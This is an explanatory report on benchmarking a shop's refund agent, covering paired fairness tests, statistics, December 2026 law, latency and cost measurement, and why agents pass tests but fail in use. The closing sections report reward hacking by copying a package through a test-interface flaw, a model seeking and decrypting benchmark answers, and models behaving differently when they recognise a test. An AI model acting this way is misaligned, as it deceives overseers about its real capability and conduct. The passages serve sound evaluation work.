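In a paired test, the team takes a golden task and changes only the protected attribute. For example, in the task about Dana Reyes's broken kettle, the team replaces the customer's name in the account, order, email address and identity record. The method comes from experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications that were identical except for the name. Because every group gets the same tasks, base rates are equal by design, and the conflict in Chouldechova's identity doesn't arise.

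Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and sex so that one unusual name couldn't determine the result, and the shop should do the same. It also has to stop its simulated customer from causing a difference. The customer is usually a language model, which might write more politely under one name than another. To prevent this, the team can fix the customer's opening messages and answers in advance, or keep the name out of the simulator's instructions.

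Models often recognise a fairness test when they can see the comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and asked for a ranking with ties allowed. The models tied all four every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show how the models treat race. The shop should run each version in a separate chat so that the agent never sees the versions together.

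The tests should also use complete conversations. Morla and colleagues cite a study in which instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in simple prompts but stopped working when the researchers added realistic detail.

Tasks have to be identical across groups, even when the team runs only a sample. In a side test by Vohra and Ravikiran, rewording the instructions seemed to create a gap of 0.32 against Black applicants. But the two groups had received different applications, and the gap fell to 0.01 once the researchers adjusted for that.

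Even a perfect paired test misses disparate impact. If older customers pay with gift cards more often and the agent handles gift cards badly, they will get worse service even if the agent ignores their age. The team can find some of these cases by checking which groups more often need the types of task with the lowest pass rates.

### How many customers per group?

To compare two separate groups with approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is

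n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. Distinguishing 60% from 50% approval therefore requires about 385 people per group (7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01).

| Approval rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,531 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 |
| 90% and 88% | about 3,840 |

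Paired tests need fewer cases because both versions in a pair use the same task. If the agent decides differently in 20% of pairs, about 155 pairs are enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points. Running one task with ten names produces a single cluster of related results, not ten independent cases.

*Can AI Judge You?* warns that finding no significant gap doesn't show that the agent is neutral. Vohra and Ravikiran guarded against this mistake by deciding in advance how large a gap would matter and checking whether their intervals excluded a gap of that size. They also added artificial gaps to some of the data. Their method estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably tell gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

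The shop could require the 95% interval for the difference in pass rates between two name groups to lie entirely within five percentage points of zero. As with the non-inferiority test for a new version, running each of the 200 tasks once per group would probably give too little data, and five times per group would be safer. The team should also edit some results to create a ten-point gap and confirm that its analysis detects it.

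### Intersecting groups and multiple comparisons

An agent can look fair by race and by sex while treating a combination of the two badly. Suppose it handles equal numbers of valid refund requests from four groups:

| Due refunds paid | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White customers | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Black customers | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The unequal treatment shows up only when each combination of race, sex and age is measured separately. Four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 24 combinations, which would require 9,240 customers at 385 per combination. The shop can run its paired tasks under many names, but it can't measure every combination precisely, so it should choose the ones that matter most for its customers and list them in the plan.

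More comparisons also mean more false alarms. With 36 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 84%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, here 0.05 × 1/36 for the first, 0.05 × 2/36 for the second, and so on. It finds the largest p-value at or below its limit, then reports that result and all those with smaller p-values.

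The number of statistically significant results depends on which comparisons are corrected together as a set. Morla and colleagues changed their rule for choosing this set after noticing that the original wording counted some data twice. Four results remained significant under the new rule, six under the old one, and three under a stricter correction. They reported all three numbers, but the shop should choose its set before testing.

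A related error arises when a team reports the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups. Even with no group effect, the highest and lowest of six scores are further apart on average than two scores are, by a factor of 2.25 if the noise is normally distributed. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared a six-group gap with the difference between two identical runs, got a ratio of about 2.4 and took it for substantial bias. They now shuffle the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and check how often the shuffled groups' average scores are spread at least as widely as the real groups' averages.

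### What recent experiments found

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 hiring, lending and medical triage requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. In the main result, none of the 36 planned comparisons with white applicants was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Requiring the model to submit its decision through a tool call did not change the results. The order of candidates mattered at least as much as race, with those listed first gaining about a tenth of a place.

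The null result has limits. The hiring ratings showed a small advantage for Black-associated names (0.047 on a five-point scale), but it was not statistically significant after correction. Hiring was the only area where the study could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported. Names were the only signal of group membership, and most runs had the models' extended reasoning switched off.

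Morla and colleagues found small differences in scores between groups, in the opposite direction to most older audits. They collected 7,909 decisions from three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores differed consistently between groups in four combinations of model and prompt, all in hiring, and names associated with white men scored lowest each time. The effect was less than a third of the standard deviation of scores across repeated identical calls. The benchmark is about agents, but each decision was a single model call and no tools ran.

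*MortarBench* (2026), which tests agents that process mortgage loan applications, found far larger differences than those found in hiring. It asked models which deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin, and varied the name attached to them. Personal names that weren't English led to a "foreign" label in 74% of cases. With company names, the paper's own agent framework reduced a Gemini model's average bias from 88% to 60%. The differences could be larger than in hiring because the question invited a guess about origin, and the name may have been the best clue available. The shop's agent faces a similar question if it has to decide whether an order looks suspicious.

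*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that every model it tested favours female-associated, older-associated, popular and stereotypically white names, though it calls its own trials contrived. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports significant demographic bias in general-purpose models compared with a specialised hiring model. The paper appears to come from Eightfold, which sells hiring software and so has an interest in that result.

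None of these experiments tested refunds, and their results differ on which groups models favour, so the shop should test for differences in either direction. It should repeat the test when it changes the model, because Vohra and Ravikiran cite research in which the direction reversed between older and newer models.

### The law in December 2026

**European Union.** Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for possible bias and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce it. It doesn't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed it. The duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The refund agent probably falls outside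 Article 10, and Article 4a creates no duty to test. But older EU directives already ban discrimination by race or sex in the supply of goods and services, including indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that help decide on hiring or promotion. Employers that use these tools must have an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined, but the law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates.

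Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027, as do California's rules on automated decisions, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The 2024 law covered only important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Zweifel-Keegan describes the new law as narrower, so it probably doesn't cover refunds. Its detailed rules were still in draft in October. Crenshaw (2026) responds to the draft for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He reports that the state's attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and objects that this promise isn't binding.

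**US federal policy.** Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact, following an order that President Trump signed in April 2025.

- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its disparate-impact rules, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission has ended its enforcement of such claims, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.
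- The health department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes the change.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending rules. Two organisations sued on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.
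- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has approved a final rule rescinding the 1978 hiring guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* dates the vote to 8 December and says that it covers the four-fifths rule.

These changes affect what agencies enforce more than what the law prohibits. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as TrustList points out, because that liability comes from a statute. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and a federal law from 1866 bans it on the basis of race in private contracts, including a shop's sales. A paired test that found worse treatment for Black-associated names would therefore be a serious legal warning in the United States. A gap that appeared only in the group comparison would matter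 more in the EU than in the United States.

In their March 2026 letter on NIST's draft, NFHA and co-signatories including the Center for Democracy and Technology and UnidosUS say that tests for discrimination should cover both disparate treatment and disparate impact. They want evaluators to document whether a benchmark can detect such disparities, and to report results separately for each protected group. Where civil-rights law applies, they want NIST to define discriminatory output as a worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess. They also ask for legal and compliance staff to help set the objectives, and for guidance on what to do when a test finds harm.

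NIST is unlikely to accept the request on disparate impact while other federal agencies are abandoning the concept. The shop can still follow the rest of the advice, most of which costs little. In particular, its plan should specify who reviews a fairness failure and what happens to the agent in the meantime.

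## How are speed and cost benchmarked?

The shop benchmarks speed by timing whole chats while a realistic number of simulated customers use the agent at once. It benchmarks cost by adding up everything it spends on a set of cases, including staff time and the cost of mistakes, and dividing the total by the number of cases that end correctly. Most public benchmarks measure something narrower, such as the speed of one model call or the fees for one run.

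### Four measures of time

| Measure | What it times | In Dana's kettle chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | From a request to the model until the first piece of its reply arrives | 0.8 seconds |
| Time per output token | The average gap between the tokens that follow | 0.02 seconds |
| Step time | One model call plus the tool call it leads to | 4.2 seconds |
| Task time | From the customer's first message to the outcome | About two minutes, including Dana's typing |

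If the model writes 150 tokens and the tool takes 0.4 seconds, the step lasts 0.8 + 150 × 0.02 + 0.4 = 4.2 seconds.

Dana notices how long the whole task takes and how long she waits for a reply to each message. Time to first token measures her wait for a reply only when the agent answers straight away. After Dana sends her identity details, the agent checks them, issues the refund and looks up the order again before it writes to her. She waits 13.4 seconds for those three steps and the 0.8 seconds before the reply starts, although every model call produced its first token in under a second. If the model reasons before answering, she waits even longer, because the first tokens are reasoning she never sees.

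Time per output token matters mainly for hidden tokens, because each one delays the agent's next step. Text on the screen is barely affected, since 50 tokens a second is several times faster than people read.

The best-known speed tests for AI hardware are the MLPerf benchmarks, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Their two main latency measures are how quickly a system starts to reply and how fast it delivers the rest, according to a press release on Business Wire. For one open model, MLCommons (2026) requires a first token within 3 seconds for 99% of requests, and at most 0.08 seconds per token after that. A stricter version for interactive use sets the limits at 2 seconds and 0.015 seconds. These limits suit a chatbot that answers each message with a single model call. At the looser limits, Dana would wait 49 seconds for the reply that took 13.4 seconds above.

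Yu and colleagues measure "latency" on their cloud-support tickets by counting output tokens instead of seconds. The count doesn't depend on how busy the server was, but it leaves out time spent waiting in queues or for slow tools. On tickets without tool calls, GPT-5 averaged 2,234 tokens per successful reply, which would take about 45 seconds at Dana's rate. GPT-4o averaged 251, but it resolved only 7% of the tickets, compared with GPT-5's 24%.

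Extra reasoning didn't always resolve more tickets. On tickets with tool calls, the reasoning version of one Qwen model wrote more than five times as many tokens as the standard version, but both resolved 11%. These models are all at least about a year old, but the shop should still test its agent with less reasoning before assuming that customers have to wait.

### Why the average misleads

If 94 of 100 chats take 20 seconds of agent time and the other six take five minutes, the average is about 37 seconds. An agent that took 37 seconds on every chat would have the same average, so the average alone doesn't show whether some users wait five minutes.

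Percentiles show the difference between the two agents. Half the chats finish within the p50, or median, time, 95% finish within the p95 time, and 99% within the p99 time. For the uneven agent, p50 is 20 seconds, and p95 and p99 are both 300 seconds. The shop should report all three, because p50 describes an ordinary chat, while p95 and p99 describe the chats that customers complain about.

### How slow steps build up

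Suppose each model call has a 1% chance of being slow, and a chat needs eight calls, one after another. The chance that none of them is slow is 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, so 7.7% of chats contain a slow call. With 20 calls per chat, 18% would. For only 1% of eight-call chats to contain a slow call, each call could have only about a 0.13% chance of being slow. The shop therefore needs to look at roughly the p99.9 of a single call to learn about the p99 of a chat.

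The calculation assumes that slow calls occur independently. If the model's provider is overloaded for ten minutes, slow calls will cluster in the chats during that time. Fewer chats than calculated will then contain a slow call, but the affected ones may contain several.

The sum of the steps' p99 times can be higher or lower than the p99 time of the whole task. In the table, a task has eight independent steps, each of which normally takes 1 second and occasionally takes 10.

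| Chance that a step takes 10 seconds | p99 of one step | Sum of eight p99 values | True p99 of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 second | 8 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 2% | 10 seconds | 80 seconds | 26 seconds |

When 1% of steps are slow, the slow times fall just outside each step's p99, so the sum of the p99s excludes them, even though 7.7% of tasks contain at least one slow step. At 2%, the sum is the time for a task in which all eight steps are slow, which practically never happens. Percentiles can't be added across steps the way averages can, and averaging the p95 values of different days gives a wrong answer for similar reasons. The harness should time the whole task and keep the individual times, so that the team can calculate any percentile from them.

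### How many runs a percentile needs

The slowest of 20 runs is a poor estimate of p99 latency, because most samples of 20 contain none of the slowest 1% of runs. The chance that n independent runs are all faster than the true p99 is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the team can say with 95% confidence after 299 runs that the true p99 is no higher than the slowest run. For p95, 59 runs are enough.

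With 299 runs, this limit depends on a single chat, which may have been exceptionally slow. With 1,000 runs, the fifth-slowest chat gives a limit at the same confidence, so one unusually slow chat no longer determines the result. The five trials of each golden task would supply 1,000 runs, but trials of the same task tend to take similar times. The team should therefore resample whole tasks to get an interval, as it does for the other measures.

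Estimates of run-to-run variation also need more runs than most teams make. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) ran 570 office tasks eight times each for most of 35 model configurations. With eight runs, the estimated standard deviation of the score has a typical error of about 27%, so one model can look steadier than another by luck. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 50 runs. These figures assume normally distributed scores. Latency has a long tail, so its standard deviation is even harder to estimate.

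### What a sound load test includes

An agent that answers one tester quickly may be slow when 50 customers arrive at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, a benchmark whose first full results appeared in November 2026. With five requests running at once on NVIDIA's newest hardware, 90% of them received a first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, it took 9.2 seconds for 90% to receive one, and each user's text arrived at a fifth of the speed. An operator concerned about its budget would still prefer the busy setting, because the hardware produced about 60 times as much text in total.

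**Arrivals and concurrency.** Customers don't wait for each other before opening a chat, so the test should start chats at random times. The usual model is a Poisson process, in which chats begin independently at a steady average rate. MLPerf uses it in some of its tests. If the shop's busiest hour brings 120 chats of five minutes each, ten will be open at once on average. Random variation alone would rarely double that number, but a van-load of damaged parcels could, because many customers would complain at the same time. The shop might test with 1, 10, 20 and 40 chats at once.

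It should report the results at those levels without drawing a smooth line between them. MLCommons (2026) explains in its introduction to the Endpoints benchmark that performance can change abruptly between two measured levels, so a smooth line may suggest speeds that nobody achieved.

If the shop rents its model, other companies' traffic also affects the model's speed. The shop can't control that traffic, but it can run the test at several times of day and on several days.

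**Whole sessions.** SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* contrasts agent sessions with ordinary speed tests, which send independent prompts of fixed length. An agent sends the conversation so far with each model call, so its requests grow. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the Endpoints data, which come from coding and office work, the median request grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the 300th. The shop's chats are far shorter, but each chat's last call will still be longer than its first. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* replays recorded coding sessions, including the delays while tools run, and the shop could do the same with its simulated chats.

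**Warm and cold caches.** Providers often store the work a model has already done on a piece of text, so that later requests starting with the same text are answered faster and usually more cheaply. A cache is warm if it holds the text and cold if it doesn't. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a coding benchmark in which the cache already held more than 95% of the input. The shop's instructions and tool definitions are the same in every chat, so the cache will usually be warm for them at midday but may be cold at four in the morning. The team should time each condition separately. It should also vary the customers and orders, because replaying Dana's chat 300 times would warm the cache for her order as well and make the agent look faster than it is.

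**Time-outs.** A chat that exceeds the time limit counts as a failure and stays in the latency data as "longer than the limit". If 20 of 1,000 chats hit a 60-second limit, p99 is over 60 seconds. Dropping those chats might lower the reported p99 to 45 seconds, and it would fall further if more of the slow chats timed out. The harness also has to check the payments database after each time-out, because the refund may have gone through before the connection failed, and a retry could then pay the customer twice.

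**Coordinated omission** is an error that occurs when the test software waits for one reply before sending the next request. If the server freezes, the software sends no new requests until it recovers, so the long waits those requests would have had are missing from the data.

The load-testing software starts each chat on a schedule fixed in advance and measures its delay from the scheduled time, because waiting for each reply before sending the next request would undercount slow responses. Suppose one request should arrive every second for 100 seconds, and the server normally answers in 0.1 seconds but freezes once for 20 seconds. Software that waits for each reply sends only one request during the freeze and records 80 fast answers and one slow one, so p95 is 0.1 seconds. With real customers, 20 requests would arrive during the freeze and wait between 1 and 20 seconds each. If the server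 then clears the backlog at once, the true p95 is 15 seconds. Within a chat, the simulated customer should still wait for the agent's reply, as a real one would.

The team should also grade the chats in the load test, because an agent that cuts its answers short will look fast. In the Endpoints benchmark, the software compares tool calls with reference answers during the speed runs. Workato, a software company that helped to build the benchmark, says the benchmark checks accuracy at three levels so that no system can win by truncating its answers. For the shop, the most useful single figure is the share of chats that end correctly and within the time limit. The team can't work this out from separate totals for accuracy and speed. If 90% of chats are correct and 95% are on time, the share that are both could be anywhere from 85% to 90%.

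### What the MLPerf results can tell the shop

MLPerf results describe hardware and the software that serves a model, not an agent, so they could help the shop only if it ran its own servers. Even then, the results of the April round, v6.0, are only partly comparable because the chipmakers entered different configurations, models and scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026).

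The results also go out of date quickly. The next round, v6.1, came out in September, and HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that better software had raised NVIDIA's performance to as much as 1.6 times its April level. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), that round also added tests of document retrieval and of agents on small local devices. A team that rents its model would learn more from an afternoon of its own load tests than from these results.

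### How infrastructure changes the score

The computers that run a test can affect how many tasks an agent completes as well as how fast it works. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the amount recommended for it, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

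The gain had two causes. Raising resources to three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate didn't change by more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above three times, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost four points. The agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, which made the test easier.

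The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the test settings are documented and matched. It also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this formally.

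A refund agent doesn't install software, so memory should matter much less to the shop. The comparable constraints are time limits, the provider's limits on requests per minute, and the speed of the order database. If the agent gets two minutes in the test copy of the shop but 30 seconds on the live site, the golden tasks will overstate its success rate. The team should copy the live limits into the test environment and record them in the plan.

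The plan also has to distinguish crashes of the test environment, which justify repeating a trial, from time-outs that a customer would experience too. If the team repeated every timed-out trial until it finished, the results would show no time-outs, even for a slow agent.

The same model can also perform differently at different hosts. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of six open models with copies that the company ran itself, and 24 of the hosted versions scored significantly lower. Chance would probably explain only a few of those. Hosts can save time and money by storing a model's weights less precisely or capping the length of its answers, and some hosts have bugs. If the shop finds a host that offers its model at half the price, it should treat the agent on that host as a new version and repeat the golden tasks.

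### The cost of a successful case

Suppose agent A costs $0.40 per run and succeeds 80% of the time, and agent B costs $0.45 and succeeds 95% of the time. The cost per success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate:

- Agent A: $0.40 / 0.80 = $0.50
- Agent B: $0.45 / 0.95 = about $0.47

The agent with the more expensive runs is slightly cheaper per success. The same formula gives the cost of retrying until the agent succeeds, if the attempts are independent and someone notices every failure. Neither condition holds well for refunds. An agent that mishandles gift cards will probably fail again on a retry, and nobody may notice a refund to the wrong card until the customer complains.

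Abbas and colleagues add four costs for each request: the model's computation, retries, human review, and the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by the damage it does. They divide the total by the share of requests that end correctly, including those a person completes.

For the shop, suppose that four in five failures are visible, for example because the agent gives up. The software retries these once. Half the retries succeed, and the rest go to staff at $4.60 each, the handover cost used for the confidence threshold. The other one in five failures are mistakes that nobody catches in time, and they cost $30 each. For simplicity, suppose also that retries cause no new mistakes.

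| For 1,000 cases | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First runs | $400 | $450 |
| Retries | $64 (160 cases) | $18 (40 cases) |
| Staff | $368 (80 cases) | $92 (20 cases) |
| Mistakes | $1,200 (40 cases) | $300 (10 cases) |
| Total | $2,032 | $860 |
| Cases that end correctly | 958 | 990 |
| Cost per correct case | $2.12 | $0.87 |

The gap between the agents has grown from three cents to $1.25. Even if its model were free, agent A would cost $1.64 per correct case, nearly twice as much as agent B. The result depends heavily on the $30 figure, so the team should repeat the calculation with $10 and $60 before relying on it.

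Cost per correct case can also make an agent that completes few requests look better than one that completes most of them. Abbas and colleagues compare a system that completes 20% of requests at $0.01 per request with one that completes 90% at $0.10 per request. The weaker system costs $0.05 per correct case and the stronger one $0.11. If a correct case is worth $1, the weaker system earns $0.19 per request after costs and the stronger one $0.80. The shop should therefore compare costs only among agents that meet its minimum success rate.

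The average is the right summary for cost, though not for latency, because the monthly bill is the average cost per chat multiplied by the number of chats. The team should still look at the most expensive 1% of chats, because an agent stuck in a loop can call the model hundreds of times. A cap on steps per chat prevents this.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

The shop can plot each option's success rate against its cost and remove the dominated options, which are those that another option beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier. The costs here cover only a single attempt, not retries or mistakes.

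| Option | Cost per case | Success rate | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | $0.10 | 70% | On the frontier |
| Agent A | $0.40 | 80% | Beaten by a mixture |
| Agent B | $0.45 | 95% | On the frontier |
| Agent B with more reasoning | $0.70 | 94% | Dominated by agent B |
| Staff | $4.00 | 98% | On the frontier |

No single option dominates agent A. But if the shop assigned cases at random, six in seven to agent B and the rest to the small model, it would pay the same $0.40 per case as with agent A, and 91% of cases would succeed. Sending the easy cases to the small model should work better still.

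Deciding which costs to count matters as much as plotting them. If retries, staff time and mistakes were included, the small model would cost about $2.50 per case, and agent B, with staff as its backup, would dominate every other option in the table. Harms that the shop refuses to price, such as revealing another customer's address, are left off the plot and have their own limits.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents such plots for nine benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks, based on 21,730 runs with nine models. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested were on the frontier, and the most expensive model was on it for only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model by price per token, was on it for seven, though partly because a very cheap model is hard to beat on both cost and accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher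 reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lowered it.

The scaffold also affected cost. On a set of web-browsing tasks, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by two percentage points, which could easily be noise. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the cost difference came from each.

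The models are more than a year old, so the shop shouldn't choose one from these rankings. It shouldn't rely on the study's latency data either, because Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of tasks in parallel and warn that providers' request limits may have caused delays that ordinary users wouldn't see. If the shop runs its golden tasks in parallel to save time, it will have the same problem and should measure speed in a separate test.

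The evaluation itself also costs money. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) calculates from the published runs that testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in model fees. At $0.45 a run, the shop's 1,000 golden trials would cost $450 and its 4,125 attack attempts about $1,860, not counting fees for the simulated customers, the attacker's model and the judge.

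The harness should log input, cached input and output tokens separately for every run, so that the team can redraw the plot at new prices without running the tests again. Prices change faster than the agent does, and Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. On their plots, Claude Opus 4.1 reached the frontier on three of eight benchmarks when they measured cost in tokens, but on only one when they measured it in dollars.

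## Why might an agent pass the tests and fail in use?

The shop's agent could pass all 200 golden tasks and still mishandle real refunds. It might have had access to the answers, or its developers might have tuned it to those tasks. The simulated customers might be easier to deal with than real ones. The agent might satisfy the grader without doing the task, or behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

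### Test cases that leak

A model may already know a test's answers if the test was in its training data, and an agent with web access can look them up. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers online and decrypt them, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 that withholds its datasets from the developers whose models it tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it can't yet help anyone choose a model for customer support.

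The shop's tasks are private, but they can still leak. A developer might put them in a public code repository, or the model's provider might train on the shop's test traffic. The most likely leak is through a staff handbook that the agent searches. If the team based some golden tasks on the handbook's worked examples, the agent can read the answers. The plan should state where the tasks are stored, who can open them and whether the provider may train on them. The team can also put a unique random string in each task file and search the agent's documents for those strings.

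### Tuning the agent to the golden tasks

Suppose the agent refunds Dana's mug along with her kettle, and a developer adds the instruction "If only the kettle is broken, don't refund the mug." Dana's task now passes, but a customer with a broken lamp and an intact shade may still get too much money back. After a few weeks of such fixes, the score mostly measures how well the instructions cover those 200 tasks.

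Automatic tuning can do the same damage faster. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study called GUARD, which edited the scaffold around an unchanged model. On 236 test tasks, the original scaffold averaged 65.8%. Always adopting the version that did best on the visible tasks reduced this to 56.1%. A stricter rule, which weighed each edit's gains against the failures it introduced, prevented the drop and gave 66.5%, but the improvement over the original is small enough to be noise.

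Some apparent fixes are luck. Liu and colleagues cite a study of coding agents in which a median of 13% of tasks switched between pass and fail when the same agent ran again. The median was the same when the scaffold was swapped. Before crediting an edit with fixing a failed task, the team should rerun the old version on that task a few times.

The main protection against overfitting is to tune on other tasks and keep the golden set as a holdout. If the developers have already read its transcripts, someone outside the project can write 50 new tasks. Suppose the agent passes 190 of the 200 old tasks (95%) and 41 of the 50 new ones (82%). The gap is 13 percentage points, give or take about 11, which suggests overfitting unless the new tasks are harder. To check, the team can run the pre-tuning version of the agent on both sets. If it scores about the same on each, difficulty doesn't explain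 the gap.

### Simulated customers who are too easy

An agent that copes only with cooperative customers would pass the golden tasks, because the language model that plays Dana gives the right order number when asked, writes clearly and stays until the end. Real customers mistype order numbers, ask about two parcels at once, answer a question the agent didn't ask, and leave partway through.

Advani's telecom results suggest that a simulator that has more information than real customers could make an agent look more honest than it is. Messy wording may also matter, although it lowered most leading models' performance only slightly in the Princeton team's airline tasks.

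The team can base the simulator's instructions on past chats, so that a realistic share of simulated customers give the wrong number first, lose patience or change their minds. Staff can then play the customer in 50 of the tasks, without seeing the pass criterion, and the team can compare the results with the simulator's on those tasks. Fifty conversations will give only a rough estimate of the difference, but the transcripts will show what staff do that the simulator never does.

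The simulator can also make a good agent fail. If the simulator departs from its instructions and accepts store credit, Dana's task ends in the wrong state even though the agent made no mistake. Staff should check a sample of failures for simulator errors and report how often they occur.

### Passing the grader without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in training that was supposed to recreate a software package. The agent exploited a flaw in its test interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during the training run and that the rewards reinforced it.

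A result can also pass a weak grader without cheating. Liu and colleagues found that five of 60 synthetic financial records passed a check on the numbers but failed the reporting requirements. A correct figure is no use to a reader if it appears under the wrong period or unit.

The shop's test results are most likely to mislead where it uses a judge. If developers keep rewriting the agent's instructions to raise the judge's score, they may end up with an agent that makes false statements in wording the judge accepts. The final run should therefore include a check that developers didn't use for tuning, such as staff reading a random sample of the cases that passed. The agent must also have no access to the expected results or the grading code.

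With the help of software, evaluators can read transcripts on a large scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the analysis found refusals and faulty tool use, both of which can make a score misleading.

### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It can make test results unreliable if the model acts differently when it recognises a test, for example by following rules more carefully than it would with a real customer.

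**Asking the model.** *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. A transcript's score was the share of a model's answers that pointed to a test. AUROC, here the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, so current models are probably better still at recognising tests.

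Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic. Which model had produced them explained 11% of the variation in their scores.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of it mentions a possible test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their absence is weak evidence that a model will behave the same way in real use. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a particular programming convention more often in tests than in real use, then altered the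 models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The gap in the convention's use was still 7% in their main model and 65% in a smaller one.

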